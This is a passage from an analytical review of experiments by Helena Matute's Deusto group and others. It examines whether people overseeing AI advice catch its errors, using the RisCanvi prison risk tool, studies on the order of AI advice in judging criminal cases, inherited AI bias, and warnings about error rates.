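# Helena Matute's work on AI errors in human-in-the-loop decision making

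## Human oversight of AI and the evidence before 2024

Helena Matute is an experimental psychologist at the University of Deusto in Bilbao, Spain, who studies how automated advice changes people's decisions. Much of her group's recent work is on whether people who check an AI's output catch its errors. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal, Matute and colleagues found that people judged criminal cases less accurately after seeing a wrong verdict from an AI. A few months earlier, Matute and Lucía Vicente had found that people can keep making an AI's mistakes when they no longer have its help. Deusto University's *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) summarises this result for general readers.

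Researchers speak of a "human in the loop" when an automated system assesses a case and a person confirms, changes or makes the final decision. For instance, software might score a loan application before a bank clerk approves or refuses it. Laws and guidelines on automated decisions in government call for human oversight, meaning that a person supervises the system and can correct or overrule it. Such oversight protects people only if the supervisor notices when the system is wrong.

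Agudo and colleagues note that for more than two decades researchers have seen people use a support system's output as a shortcut instead of looking for other information or thinking the decision through. Studies in fields as different as aviation and health care have recorded automation bias, which is the excessive acceptance of an automated system's output when that output is wrong. In a 2017 study by Lyell and colleagues, errors in electronic prescribing rose by 56.9% when the software wrongly indicated that a drug was unsuitable for the patient.

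Anchoring is a more general effect, with or without a machine, in which the first piece of information people receive pulls their later judgments towards it. When people are asked whether a house is worth more or less than a million euros, their own estimates tend to drift towards a million. A computer's rating can have the same effect, even on someone who rejects it. For example, an official who would have called an inmate low risk might see a mistaken rating of "high" and settle on "medium". The official has overruled the system but still moved towards its mistake. Counting only how often people overrule a system would not detect this influence.

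### RisCanvi

The Deusto group modelled its experiments on RisCanvi, a system that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend or behave dangerously. Staff update the assessment every six months. A short version uses ten items to rate the risk as low or high. The full version uses 43 items, including criminal history, schooling and impulsiveness, to rate it as low, medium or high. When an inmate applies for parole, the report to the judge includes the result (Pascual, 2021, *RisCanvi*, El País).

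Much of the arithmetic can be done by hand. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit for the Catalan justice department, sets out the short version's rule for violence inside prison. An inmate who is serving a sentence starts at minus 3. A history of violence, behaviour problems in prison, and problems with drugs or alcohol each add 3 points, and a lack of money adds 2. The cut-off for "high" is 5. A convict with a history of violence and a lack of money, but no other problem on the list, therefore scores 2 and is rated low risk.

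The Deusto group was interested in the order of events. According to Agudo and colleagues, RisCanvi shows its rating first, and an official then presses one button to confirm it or another to modify it. The official never has to state a judgment formed without the rating. The group cites a report by Saura and Aragó that officials disagree with the algorithm only 3.2% of the time. Yet only 18% of the inmates RisCanvi classed as high risk reoffended, a figure that officials do not see while they work and probably do not know.

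Put side by side, the two numbers look like a textbook case of automation bias. Both need some care.

Martínez Garay (2016) calculated the 18% figure in *Errores conceptuales en la estimación de riesgo de reincidencia*, using an official Catalan study that followed people released in 2010 until the end of 2013. Of the 301 inmates rated moderate or high risk, 54 (17.94%) reoffended violently. Among those rated high risk, the share was 26.2%.

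| RisCanvi rating | People | Reoffended violently | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 130 | 34 | 26.2% |
| Moderate | 171 | 20 | 11.7% |
| Low | 347 | 16 | 4.6% |
| All | 648 | 70 | 10.8% |

The ratings were informative, since people in the high group reoffended violently more than five times as often as people in the low group. But violent reoffending was rare, and even a useful test raises many false alarms when the event it predicts is rare. Martínez Garay points out that the official study had highlighted a much more flattering figure, the tool's sensitivity of 77%, which is the share of actual reoffenders it had rated high or moderate. An official deciding about an inmate needs to know what share of people rated high or moderate reoffend, which the study did not report.

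The 3.2% is harder to date because Agudo and colleagues don't say what period it covers. In July 2021 Jordi Camps, the head of rehabilitation services in the Catalan prison administration, told Pascual that staff changed the rating in even fewer cases, 1%.

There are newer data on the algorithm, but hardly any on the people who use it. Dribia Data Research ran the current version of RisCanvi on people released in 2015, whom researchers had tracked for up to five years. The full version rated as high risk 27.7% of those who returned to prison for a violent offence and 9.9% of those who did not. About 7% of the group returned for a violent offence, so these rates imply that some 17 or 18% of the people rated high did so, and around 12% of those rated high or medium. These shares are no better than the older figures, though violent reoffending was also rarer in this group, which by itself lowers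 the shares. The auditors concluded that RisCanvi identifies low risk well and high risk poorly, and that overall it distinguishes reoffenders from others about as well as similar tools abroad. Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, reached the same conclusion about low and high risk for violent reoffending. In February 2025 the justice department said that it was working on a recalibration and hoped to have it running that year, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025).

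None of this includes a new count of how often officials overrule the system. *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds* (Desmarais, 2024) quotes Gemma Galdon Clavell, whose company Eticas did its own critical audit, as saying there is "no measurement and no inside data" on how staff handle the algorithm's suggestions.

### Why high agreement is not proof

Automation bias means accepting output that is wrong, but an agreement rate counts every acceptance, right or wrong. Most of RisCanvi's output is not obviously wrong. More than half of the people in the 2010 group had a low rating, and 95.4% of those did not reoffend violently, so an official who confirmed every low rating would usually have been right.

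The high ratings are harder to judge because it is unclear what counts as an error. Of the 130 people rated high, 96 did not reoffend violently. But if a high rating means a roughly one in four chance of violent reoffending, compared with one in nine for the whole group, it was not wrong about an inmate just because that inmate did not reoffend. It is also unclear whether officials would do better by overruling the algorithm more often. Carlos Castillo, a computer scientist at Pompeu Fabra University who has studied it, told Pascual that people given the same 43 items predict about as well as RisCanvi does.

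Officials also influence the rating before they see it. Pascual reports that the algorithm uses assessments that prison staff enter, along with records such as sentence length and sanctions. A psychologist who has just recorded that an inmate is impulsive and has little support will not be surprised by a high score, so some of the agreement between officials and the algorithm reflects the staff's own assessments.

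Disagreeing with the rating also takes an extra step. Agudo and colleagues mention that a different person must validate any change an official makes, while confirming the rating seems to require no such validation. The legal scholar Martínez Cristóbal argues from regulations, technical evaluations and institutional documents that Spanish professionals set their own judgment aside. He blames both automation bias and pressure within the administration to be cautious. These are different problems. An official who thinks the rating is wrong but confirms it to stay out of trouble has not been misled by the machine, so better training in spotting errors would not help.

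Even so, two people who separately assessed 43 items would be unlikely to choose the same one of three levels 97 times out of 100. The most likely explanation is that many officials never form a separate judgment, as one would expect when the procedure does not ask for one. They would have little to base one on if they tried, since Dribia Data Research found that the software does not clearly show them why it gave a particular rating. The prison figures do not show what the same officials would have decided without seeing the rating. Finding that out requires an experiment, preferably with cases where the right answer is known.

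### Conflicting results in the laboratory

Several experiments of this kind were done before 2024, some with very similar material, and their results did not match the impression that RisCanvi gives. The descriptions below come from Agudo and colleagues.

Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) asked participants to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants first answered on their own, then saw a computer program's prediction and answered again. The researchers also told them that the program was right 68% of the time. Participants changed their prediction in only a minority of cases, so they accepted the program's advice less readily than officials in Catalonia, who accept nearly all the advice they get.

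The researchers thought that the program's known error rate of 32% had probably made people wary. The Deusto group suspected that it also mattered that these participants had committed themselves to an answer before seeing the computer's prediction. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because every participant both knew the error rate and answered first. It is also limited as evidence about oversight, because people who stick to their first answer resist good advice as well as bad, and a supervisor who ignores the system is not usefully catching its errors.

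Green and Chen (2019) did vary the order. Their participants estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely a defendant was to fail to appear in court or be arrested before trial. Some saw no algorithm, some saw its assessment before answering, and some answered once before seeing the assessment and again afterwards. The assessment was sometimes wrong, as those of real tools are. The group that answered both before and after seeing it was the most accurate. This is good evidence that order affects the overall quality of decisions, but weaker evidence that it affects whether people catch errors, because the reported result appears to combine cases where the algorithm was right with cases where it was wrong.

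In another experiment from the same year, Green and Chen changed the defendant's race. Participants followed the algorithm more when it predicted high risk for a black defendant or low risk for a white one. Agudo and colleagues interpreted this as people agreeing with the algorithm when it confirmed their prejudices. If that is right, there may be no single level of trust to measure, because prejudice can lead the same person to defer to a system in one case and overrule it in the next.

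The clearest result on wrong advice came from outside criminal justice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people a dish and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, so as to replace the dish with a similar-tasting one that had less. An AI made suggestions, some of them wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, people who had answered before seeing it did better than people who saw it first, and they followed it less often. The researchers suggested that having to answer first acts as a cognitive forcing function, a step built into a task that makes people stop and reason instead of taking the quick answer. Even so, every group that received wrong advice showed some automation bias.

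These experiments suggest that people may resist a computer's errors better when they have made up their own minds first. However, the experiments are hard to compare with one another or with the work of prison officials. Agudo and colleagues note that studies in this field differ in their participants, tasks and countries, and in whether people are told how accurate the system is. They also differ in whether the system is called an "algorithm", a "computer program" or "artificial intelligence", whether it makes mistakes, and whether participants learn afterwards if they were right. Grgić-Hlača's participants, for example, knew the program's accuracy and judged before they saw its output. Officials using RisCanvi see the rating first and do not see how often such ratings come true. Either difference could explain why Grgić-Hlača's participants so rarely followed the program, while the officials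 so rarely depart from RisCanvi's rating.

The timing of the advice is also on that list, and the Deusto group thought that researchers had neglected it. In public offices, officials typically see the system's assessment first and then only validate or modify it. Yet Agudo and colleagues could cite only five studies that had varied when people received the advice.

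## The 2024 experiments on AI advice before and after human judgment

Agudo and colleagues ran two experiments in which people judged criminal cases with the help of an AI. Half the participants saw the AI's verdict before giving their own, and the other half saw it afterwards. The participants judged whether a defendant was guilty, whereas RisCanvi estimates whether an inmate will reoffend. The researchers chose this task because they thought people without legal training would find it easier to decide about a past act than to predict a future one.

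### One case in both orders

In a homicide case, for example, the participant reads a short description and seven witness statements that all point towards innocence, five clearly and two less clearly. The statements come from ForenPsy 1.0, a bank of 45 testimonies for three criminal cases. Volunteers had previously rated how strongly each testimony suggested guilt or innocence, so the correct verdict in these experiments is the one the testimonies support.

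In the AI-first order, the next screen shows the AI's assessment of the probability of guilt, which is always either high or low. In this case it is "high", which is wrong. The participant presses one button to confirm the assessment or another to modify it. The second button opens a list of high, medium and low. On another screen, which no longer shows the AI's assessment, the participant then chooses from the same list to close the case.

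In the judgment-first order, the participant chooses high, medium or low straight after reading the testimonies. The AI's "high" appears only after that choice, with the buttons to confirm or modify it.

| Order | After the testimonies | Last step |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first | See the AI's assessment and confirm or modify it | Give own judgment |
| Judgment-first | Give own judgment | See the AI's assessment and confirm or modify it |

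Each participant gave two judgments on each case, one with the AI's assessment on screen and one without. In an office that uses a system like RisCanvi, the process would end when the official pressed a button, but the researchers added a separate judgment to the AI-first order so that both groups would answer the same questions.

Instead of using a real AI, the researchers set the assessments themselves and made one in three wrong, which they considered close to the error rate of real systems. They did not tell the participants this rate, since officials usually don't know it either. A wrong assessment was always the opposite of what the testimonies supported.

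### Experiment 1

The first experiment had 150 participants from Spain, recruited online. Each judged three cases (a homicide, a threat and a trespass) in random order. The AI was right about the first two cases and wrong about the last, which the researchers call the incorrect trial.

| Result | Judgment-first (74 people) | AI-first (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment right when the AI was wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
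| Own judgment right in both cases where the AI was right | 35.1% | 63.2% |
| Right at the confirm-or-modify step when the AI was wrong | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Gave the AI's wrong verdict at that step | 13.5% | 19.7% |

The top row shows the study's main result. Before seeing the AI's mistake, 49 of 74 people judged the case correctly, compared with 28 of 76 who had already seen it. A gap this large would very rarely arise by chance (p < 0.001), and a computer had randomly assigned people to the groups. Taking the AI's assessment off the screen hardly helped the AI-first group. In that group, 26 people were right while they could see the assessment and 28 just after it was removed.

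Correct advice had the opposite effect. After seeing it, 63.2% of people got both cases right, compared with 35.1% of those who judged unaided. The second figure is low partly because it requires two right answers.

When participants in the judgment-first group saw the AI's wrong assessment, the number with the right verdict fell from 49 to 32, so at least 17 people abandoned a correct answer. After the change, 43.2% of the group had the right verdict, which was not significantly better than the 34.2% in the AI-first group (p = 0.256). Agudo and colleagues concluded that an AI's errors are likely to compromise the final decision even when an accurate human judgment comes first.

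Their explanation is plausible, but no group answered twice without an AI, so some of the 17 may have wavered simply because they were asked again.

### Rejecting the AI without being right

The researchers counted people as compliant if their final answer in the confirm-or-modify step matched the AI's verdict, whichever button they had pressed. By that measure the human supervisors did well, since only 25 of the 150 complied with the AI's wrong assessment.

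Yet only 58 people gave the right verdict at that step. The paper does not say how many chose "medium", but the AI's verdict and the right one were at opposite ends of the three-point scale, so anyone who gave neither must have chosen the middle. By subtraction, that was 67 people, 35 in the AI-first group and 32 in the judgment-first group, which is more than gave the right verdict.

The researchers included the middle option so that they could measure compliance with the AI separately from accuracy. If the only options had been "high" and "low", everyone who rejected the AI's mistaken answer would have been right by default. The third option made it possible for a person to reject the AI's answer and still choose one that the evidence didn't support.

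The AI did not cause all of this hedging. Before seeing its assessment, 25 of the 74 people in the judgment-first group had already given an answer other than the right one. So at most 25 chose "medium" before seeing the assessment, and 32 chose it afterwards. Some people evidently found the case unclear from the start, perhaps because of the two ambiguous testimonies.

AI advice does not always make people less decisive. In an experiment with 876 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), displaying advice cut the share of answers in which people suspended judgment by 33 percentage points. The two results may be compatible. Someone who has read seven testimonies and then sees an AI contradict them can choose "medium" as a compromise, while someone who has not yet formed a view has nothing to weigh the advice against.

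### Experiment 2

The first experiment's measurement was coarse because it used only one incorrect trial and a three-point scale. For the second experiment, which they preregistered, Agudo and colleagues recruited 260 Spanish speakers, most of them from Mexico or Spain, and gave each person nine cases. The AI was wrong about three cases, but never the first, so that participants could build some confidence in it. Participants now gave their own judgments on a scale from 0 (low probability of guilt) to 100 (high probability). The confirm-or-modify step still had three options.

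The researchers also made the cases easier by dropping the ambiguous testimonies and keeping five clear ones per case. They reasoned that if an AI could mislead people even when the verdict was obvious, the problem was serious. Three cases came from the first experiment. The team wrote the other six with ChatGPT and edited them, and 52 employees of a Spanish technology consultancy rated the new testimonies.

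The table gives the average ratings of guilt in people's own judgments.

| Testimonies point to | AI's assessment | Judgment-first | AI-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocence | Wrong | 18.1 | 28.2 |
| Guilt | Wrong | 79.8 | 70.8 |
| Innocence | Right | 18.9 | 16.9 |
| Guilt | Right | 77.8 | 81.3 |

A wrong assessment again made the judgments that followed it less accurate. People who had seen one rated innocent-looking defendants about 10 points guiltier, and guilty-looking defendants 9 points less guilty, than people who had not. Both differences were statistically significant, but on average people still leaned the right way. For innocent-looking defendants, the average rating rose from 18 to 28, which is a weaker judgment of innocence but still far from a judgment of guilt.

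Compliance was low here too, and similar in both orders. In the judgment-first group, 21.1% of people complied with at least one of the three wrong assessments, compared with 24.2% in the AI-first group. At the confirm-or-modify step, 31.3% and 29.5% were right about all three cases. The shares in Experiment 1 were similarly low, but this measure was stricter because a single "medium" in three cases counted as a failure. The remaining 122 people, 61 in each group, never accepted a wrong assessment but chose "medium" at least once.

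The researchers wrote that the late advice had again brought the judgment-first group down to the level of the other group. Experiment 2 gives little direct support for this, because people gave a number before seeing the AI's advice and chose one of three words afterwards. Someone who had rated a defendant at 35 could well choose "medium" without having changed their mind. Only Experiment 1 used the same scale before and after late advice, with 74 people judging one case each.

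### Whether correct advice helped

In Experiment 2, Agudo and colleagues found no difference between the groups when the AI was right. They suggested that correct support is less beneficial than it may seem, which understates their finding.

A person who judges well gives high ratings to defendants who look guilty and low ratings to those who look innocent, so the gap between these ratings is a measure of accuracy. In the cases where the AI was right, the gap was 58.9 points among people who judged unaided and 64.4 among people who had already seen the AI's correct assessment. The researchers tested this 5.5-point difference as an interaction between the group and the direction of the testimonies, and it was statistically significant (p = 0.022).

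Their conclusion rests instead on separate comparisons for innocent-looking and guilty-looking defendants, neither of which was significant (p = 0.575 and p = 0.139). Each comparison covers only part of the 5.5 points and had to meet a stricter threshold because the researchers made several comparisons. Correct advice probably helped a little, but wrong advice had a larger, harmful effect, narrowing the gap by 19.1 points.

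This can happen even if people are not especially prone to believing mistakes. Treating an AI assessment of "high" as 100 on the scale and "low" as 0 gives a measure of how far people moved towards the AI. When the AI was wrong about an innocent-looking defendant, the average rating rose from 18.1 to 28.2, which is 12% of the way to 100. For guilty-looking defendants, the figure was 11%. When the AI was right, the figures were 11% and 16%, respectively.

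So on average, participants gave the AI about the same modest weight whether it was right or wrong. Wrong assessments changed their judgments more because they were much further from what participants would otherwise have thought. This is still a failure of supervision because, with five clear testimonies available, participants should have given a wrong assessment less weight than a right one, or none. Ratings of innocent-looking defendants varied more among those who had seen a wrong assessment (a standard deviation of 22.5, against 15.2), which suggests that the AI influenced some people a lot and others hardly at all.

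### How often the AI can be wrong

If correct advice helps and wrong advice harms, the two must cancel out at some error rate. Agudo and colleagues did not calculate that rate, but their results are enough for a rough estimate.

Let G be the average gain in accuracy from seeing a correct assessment first, L the average loss from seeing a wrong one, and e the share of assessments that are wrong. Seeing the AI first stops improving people's own judgments when

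(1 − e) × G = e × L, which gives e = G / (G + L).

In Experiment 2, correct advice improved ratings by an average of 2.75 points (2.0 for innocent-looking defendants and 3.5 for guilty-looking ones). Wrong advice worsened them by an average of 9.55 points (10.1 and 9.0, respectively). At these averages, the gains and losses would cancel out if about 22% of the advice were wrong (2.75 / (2.75 + 9.55)).

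For Experiment 1, the paper reports only the share of people who were right in both of the cases where the AI was correct, so accuracy in a single case has to be estimated. If success in one case is independent of success in the other, single-case accuracy is the square root of that share. That gives 79.5% after correct advice and 59.3% without it, a gain of 20.2 points. The loss from wrong advice was 29.4 points (66.2% minus 36.8%), so the break-even rate is 20.2 / (20.2 + 29.4), or about 41%.

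Independence is a strong assumption, since someone who reads one case carefully probably reads the next one carefully too. The estimate would rise to 49% if the same people always got both cases right, and fall to 32% if nobody ever got both wrong.

The fictitious AI was wrong 33% of the time, which lies between the two main estimates of the break-even error rate. Experiment 1 suggests that seeing such a system's advice first would slightly improve people's own judgments overall, while Experiment 2 suggests it would slightly worsen them. The difficulty of the cases may explain much of the difference. In Experiment 1, unaided participants misjudged about four in ten of the cases the AI got right, so good advice could correct many errors. In Experiment 2, the evidence was so clear that good advice could add little. The experiments also measure accuracy differently, one by counting correct verdicts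 and the other in points on a scale. Neither estimate should be used as a safety threshold for a real system.

Many AI systems make far fewer mistakes than this one. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked people whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In their first experiment, 80 participants saw the advice immediately in some rounds and had to request it in others. Overall accuracy was about the same either way. People did slightly better with immediate advice when the AI was right, and there was weak evidence that they did worse with it when the AI was wrong. This resembles the pattern in the Deusto experiments, though people who can request advice don't have to commit to an answer first.

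### Which order gives better final verdicts

The break-even rates compare the judgments people make after seeing an AI's advice with those they make unaided. People who judge first also see the advice before giving their final verdict, so the rates do not compare the final verdicts of the two orders. An institution choosing between the orders would want that comparison.

The 2024 study does not settle whether judging before seeing the AI's advice helps people when the AI is wrong. Its results are compatible with no benefit, but also with a useful one. At the confirm-or-modify step of Experiment 1, the judgment-first group was 9 points more accurate when the AI was wrong. With so few participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 points worse to 25 points better. In Experiment 2 the difference was under 2 points, with an interval from about 9 points worse to 13 points better.

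A newer experiment did find a benefit from judging first. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to judge first, see the AI's recommendation first, or work without AI. The trainees read descriptions of classroom situations and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI's recommendations were right according to a panel of experts, and half contained a deliberate error.

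When the recommendation was misleading, participants who had judged first had 1.9 times the other group's odds of a fully correct final answer and were much less likely to copy the AI's answer completely. When the recommendation was right, they did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Two features of Yan's design may explain the contrast. Each participant faced six misleading recommendations, which makes a real difference easier to detect. Participants also chose from four plans and four reasons, with no "medium" between the AI's answer and their own. The Deusto participants could give up a correct verdict by moving one step along the scale, which is easier than adopting a different plan.

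### Laypeople and professionals

Agudo and colleagues reported that only 12 of the 150 people in Experiment 1 had worked or studied in the field of justice. They acknowledged that prison or court officials would have been more suitable. They used laypeople because laypeople are easier to recruit and because, they wrote, earlier work had shown that laypeople and professionals behave alike.

Green and Chen (2020), whom they cite, were more cautious. They tested online workers on bail and loan decisions, and named the use of laypeople as their study's main limitation. They expected "significant differences" between how laypeople and trained experts use algorithms, partly because professionals care about their identity and autonomy. They defended experiments with laypeople as a quick source of preliminary findings, and pointed to research showing that judges were susceptible to framing effects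 in much the same way as other people.

A direct comparison suggests that professionals revise their predictions more often than other people do after seeing an algorithm's advice. In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) asked people to predict reoffending, then showed them the prediction of an algorithm based on RisCanvi and let them revise their answer. Participants with a background in criminology, social work or the prison system, some of whom used RisCanvi at work, changed 37% of their predictions. Members of the public changed about 26%, and data scientists 13%.

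The group of professionals was small. Revising a prediction is not necessarily a mistake, and predictions generally became more accurate after people saw the algorithm's output. But the result gives no reason to assume that trained officials would have changed their judgments less than the Deusto volunteers did when the AI was wrong.

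## Whether people keep an AI's errors, and whether warnings help

People can keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. In a 2023 study by Vicente and Matute, volunteers diagnosed a fictitious disease from images of tissue, based on whether most of the cells were dark or light. Some volunteers worked with a simulated AI that was always wrong about samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells, and right about all the others. In the second of three experiments, these volunteers misclassified 35% of the 40/60 samples, while people working alone misclassified 6%. After the researchers switched the AI off, people who had used it still misclassified 18% of new 40/60 samples, compared with 5% for the others. Vicente and Matute call this carry-over the inheritance of AI bias.

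### A test with medical students

The volunteers in 2023 were psychology students and people from an online panel. Future doctors might take a diagnosis more seriously and rely less on the machine. To test this, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (*Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, 2025) gave the task, which required no medical knowledge, to 86 first-year and third-year medical students.

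Half the students, chosen at random, had the AI's help and half worked alone. After some practice, they classified 60 samples, ten each of six mixtures ranging from 80% dark to 80% light. The AI placed a label, "positive" or "negative", above each image. It mislabelled all ten 40/60 samples. None of these appeared among the first ten samples, so that students would not lose trust in the AI straight away. Everyone then classified 25 new samples without help. Five of these contained equal numbers of dark and light cells, so they had no right answer. The students did not learn in either phase whether their answers were correct.

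| Result | AI group | Unassisted group |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 40/60 samples, AI on | 35% | 1% |
| Errors on 40/60 samples, AI off | 26% | 1% |
| Equal samples classified in the direction of the AI's error | 76% | 39% |
| Errors on all other samples, AI on | under 1% | 1% |
| Errors on all other samples, AI off | under 1% | 2% |

The medical students were no more resistant to the AI's mistake than the earlier volunteers. They also extended it to equal samples, which the AI had never labelled.

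In 2023, Vicente and Matute considered two explanations for why people keep an AI's errors. People who have leaned on an AI may need time to start paying full attention again, or they may have learned a new rule from its labels. The evidence favours the second explanation. In the third experiment of 2023, the error rate on 40/60 samples fell only from 37% to 33% when the AI was turned off, even though the unassisted phase lasted 40 samples. Inattention alone also wouldn't explain why people classified the equal samples in the AI's direction.

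*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) describes the AI's error as a shifted threshold. If a dark majority means disease, the correct threshold is 50% dark cells. An AI that labels 40/60 samples positive and 30/70 samples negative behaves as if the threshold were between 30% and 40%. A student who adopts this threshold will misjudge the 40/60 samples and also call the equal ones positive. A student who moves only partway, to 45%, will get the 40/60 samples right but still call the equal ones positive, as the AI would. That would explain why the gap between the groups was larger on the equal samples (37 points) than on the 40/60 samples (25 points).

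The same idea casts doubt on a benefit that Vicente and colleagues report. With the AI off, students who had used it made slightly fewer errors on the remaining samples than students who had not (p = 0.012), which the researchers interpret as a modest gain in skill. But the hardest of those samples were 60% dark, which is further from a cut-off of 35% than from one of 50%, so the students may have made fewer errors there because of the bias they had picked up. The researchers also seem to have calculated the p-value as if every classification were independent, although one student's answers tend to resemble each other. With 43 students in each group, such a small difference would not otherwise be significant. This problem hardly matters for the 40/60 samples, because the differences there are large.

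How long the bias lasts is unknown. Vicente and Matute wrote in 2023 that biased advice can influence people in the long term, but their participants went straight from one phase to the next, and later versions of the task took about 14 minutes. Vicente and colleagues call for tests after a break. The closest evidence from practice is a case study by Kwong and colleagues, who reported that a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. In independent laboratory experiments, Glickman and Sharot found that people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased themselves in several kinds of task (*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, 2025).

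### Three experiments on warnings

Practice without the AI does not seem to protect people. In the third experiment of 2023, half the participants began alone and misclassified 7% of the 40/60 samples. When the AI came on, their error rate rose to 37%. (Unlike the judgment-first order of the 2024 experiments, this was practice on other samples.)

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, tested warning people about the AI's errors beforehand. They kept the task of 60 samples with the AI and 25 without. Ten of the 60 were critical samples, all of one type, and the AI was again wrong about every one. The critical samples were 40/60 in the first experiment and 60/40 in the other two.

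In Experiment 1, 175 university students read a short description of the AI. One group also read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and another that 80% were correct. The third group got no figure. The true error rate was 16.7%, which the researchers rounded to keep the message simple.

Experiment 2, with 198 people recruited online, used a general warning instead. Everyone read that AI recommendations can help to reduce human error. Half also read that AI systems are not infallible and "can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". Because the other half read only praise, the warning may look more effective than it would against a neutral description.

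Experiment 3 repeated this with 243 people and added a group that read the warning but never had the AI's help. The table shows the average error rates on the critical samples. The Experiment 2 rates combine two subgroups that the paper lists separately.

| Group | People | First 60 samples | Last 25 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 64 | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 52 | 20% | 13% |
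| Experiment 1: no figure | 59 | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 2: warned | 100 | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 2: not warned | 98 | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 3: warned | 81 | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: not warned | 84 | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3: never had the AI | 78 | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that warnings can reduce the influence of wrong advice and the inheritance of bias. They also recommend stating an AI's error rate rather than its accuracy. The evidence for these claims varies a good deal.

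### Error rate or accuracy

The recommendation about framing has the weakest support. The "20% wrong" group made the fewest errors, but it did significantly better than the group without a figure only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase (p = 0.022). The "80% correct" group did not do significantly better than the group without a figure. These results don't show that the "20% wrong" message works better than the "80% correct" message, because the two groups did not differ significantly when compared directly (p = 0.997).

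The two framings may still differ in their effect. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations puts the "20% wrong" message 7 points ahead while the AI was on, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 points worse to 19 points better. Kim and Song, whom Vicente and Matute cite, tested the same framings in a different task and found that both made people less likely to accept the AI's recommendations than no information did, with no difference between the two. The new results are compatible with that pattern. They are also compatible with what Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suspect, that knowing an AI's error rate makes people wary.

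Experiment 1 is also weak evidence about inheritance. With the AI off, the groups' error rates did not differ significantly, although they appear to show a clear trend (7%, 13% and 19%).

### Whether the general warning protects people

Experiment 2 has the most favorable result for warnings. Over the whole task, warned people made fewer errors on the critical samples than unwarned people (p = 0.005), and the difference was about the same whether the AI was on or off.

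In Experiment 3, the same warning barely helped while the AI was on. Warned people got 32% of the critical samples wrong and unwarned people 35%, compared with 4% for people who worked alone. Vicente and Matute still argue that the warning limited how much people inherited the AI's errors, because in the last phase unwarned people made significantly more errors than those who had never had the AI (p = 0.001), while warned people did not (p = 0.485).

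This argument has the same flaw as the one about framing, because warned and unwarned people did not differ significantly in that phase. The error rate was 6% in the unassisted group, 15% in the warned group and 24% in the unwarned group, so the warned group was 9 percentage points from both the group it supposedly resembled and the group it supposedly outperformed.

The p-value of 0.485 also makes the warned group look closer to the unassisted group than it was. It is corrected for multiple comparisons, apparently all 36 pairings across three groups and three blocks of trials. This correction reduces false positives but makes real differences easier to miss, which is a problem when the claim is that there is no difference. Without it, the paper's test statistic (t = 2.08) corresponds to p = 0.04, so the warned group probably kept some inherited bias.

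Experiments 2 and 3 used the same warning and the same type of critical sample, so it makes sense to combine them. An average weighted by each experiment's precision, again based on the published averages and standard deviations, suggests that the warning cut errors by about 9 points with the AI on (95% confidence interval 1 to 16) and about 12 points with it off (5 to 18). The warning therefore probably helps, though Experiment 3 alone is not enough to establish this. Both reductions are much smaller than the harm in Experiment 3, where people with the AI made around 30 points more errors than people without it.

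It is less clear why the warning would help once the AI is off. Vicente and Matute argue that warned people follow the AI less and so don't learn its rule. That fits Experiment 2, but in Experiment 3 warned people followed the wrong advice almost as often as the others. If they still inherited less of the bias, there must be another reason. Perhaps some went along with the labels without believing them.

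The warnings also did not stop the bias from spreading to the equal samples. In Experiment 2, warned people classified 59% of these samples in the direction of the AI's error, compared with 66% for unwarned people, but the difference was not significant. In Experiment 1, the rates for all three groups were between 45% and 54%, again with no significant difference. A partly shifted cut-off could explain why a warning reduces errors on the critical samples but leaves this tendency largely intact.

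The researchers also wondered whether the kind of mistake matters. In Experiment 1, people made more errors when the AI called healthy tissue diseased than when it missed the disease, perhaps because a false alarm seemed less dangerous. They tested this in Experiments 2 and 3 and found no significant effect.

### Noticing errors and following them anyway

Most participants knew that the AI made mistakes. In Experiment 2, 93% of warned people and 82% of unwarned people said afterwards that they had detected errors. In Experiment 3, the figures were 85% and 81%, and those who had noticed errors estimated the error rate at about 20%, close to the true 16.7%.

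In Experiment 3, unwarned people who noticed that the AI made errors still did worse on the critical samples than people working alone. Unwarned people got 35% of these samples wrong on average, and 19% of them noticed no errors. Even if that 19% had followed every wrong recommendation, the others must have got at least about a fifth of the critical samples wrong, compared with 4% for people working alone.

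People can know how often an AI is wrong without recognizing when it is wrong. In Experiment 1, people who were given no figure estimated the AI's error rate most accurately (22%) but also followed its wrong advice the most. They made more errors in the second half of the AI-assisted phase than in the first, so experience with the AI did not make them more careful.

People varied a lot, however, in how much of the wrong advice they followed. Those who followed more of it also rated the AI as more helpful and trusted AI in healthcare more. Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI* connects a similar result from 2023 with psychologist Celeste Kidd's idea that people are more easily influenced by sources they consider intelligent. That may be right, but the participants rated helpfulness and trust after the task, and someone who had just followed the AI sixty times might call it helpful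 because they had followed it.

### The objection that the task was too easy

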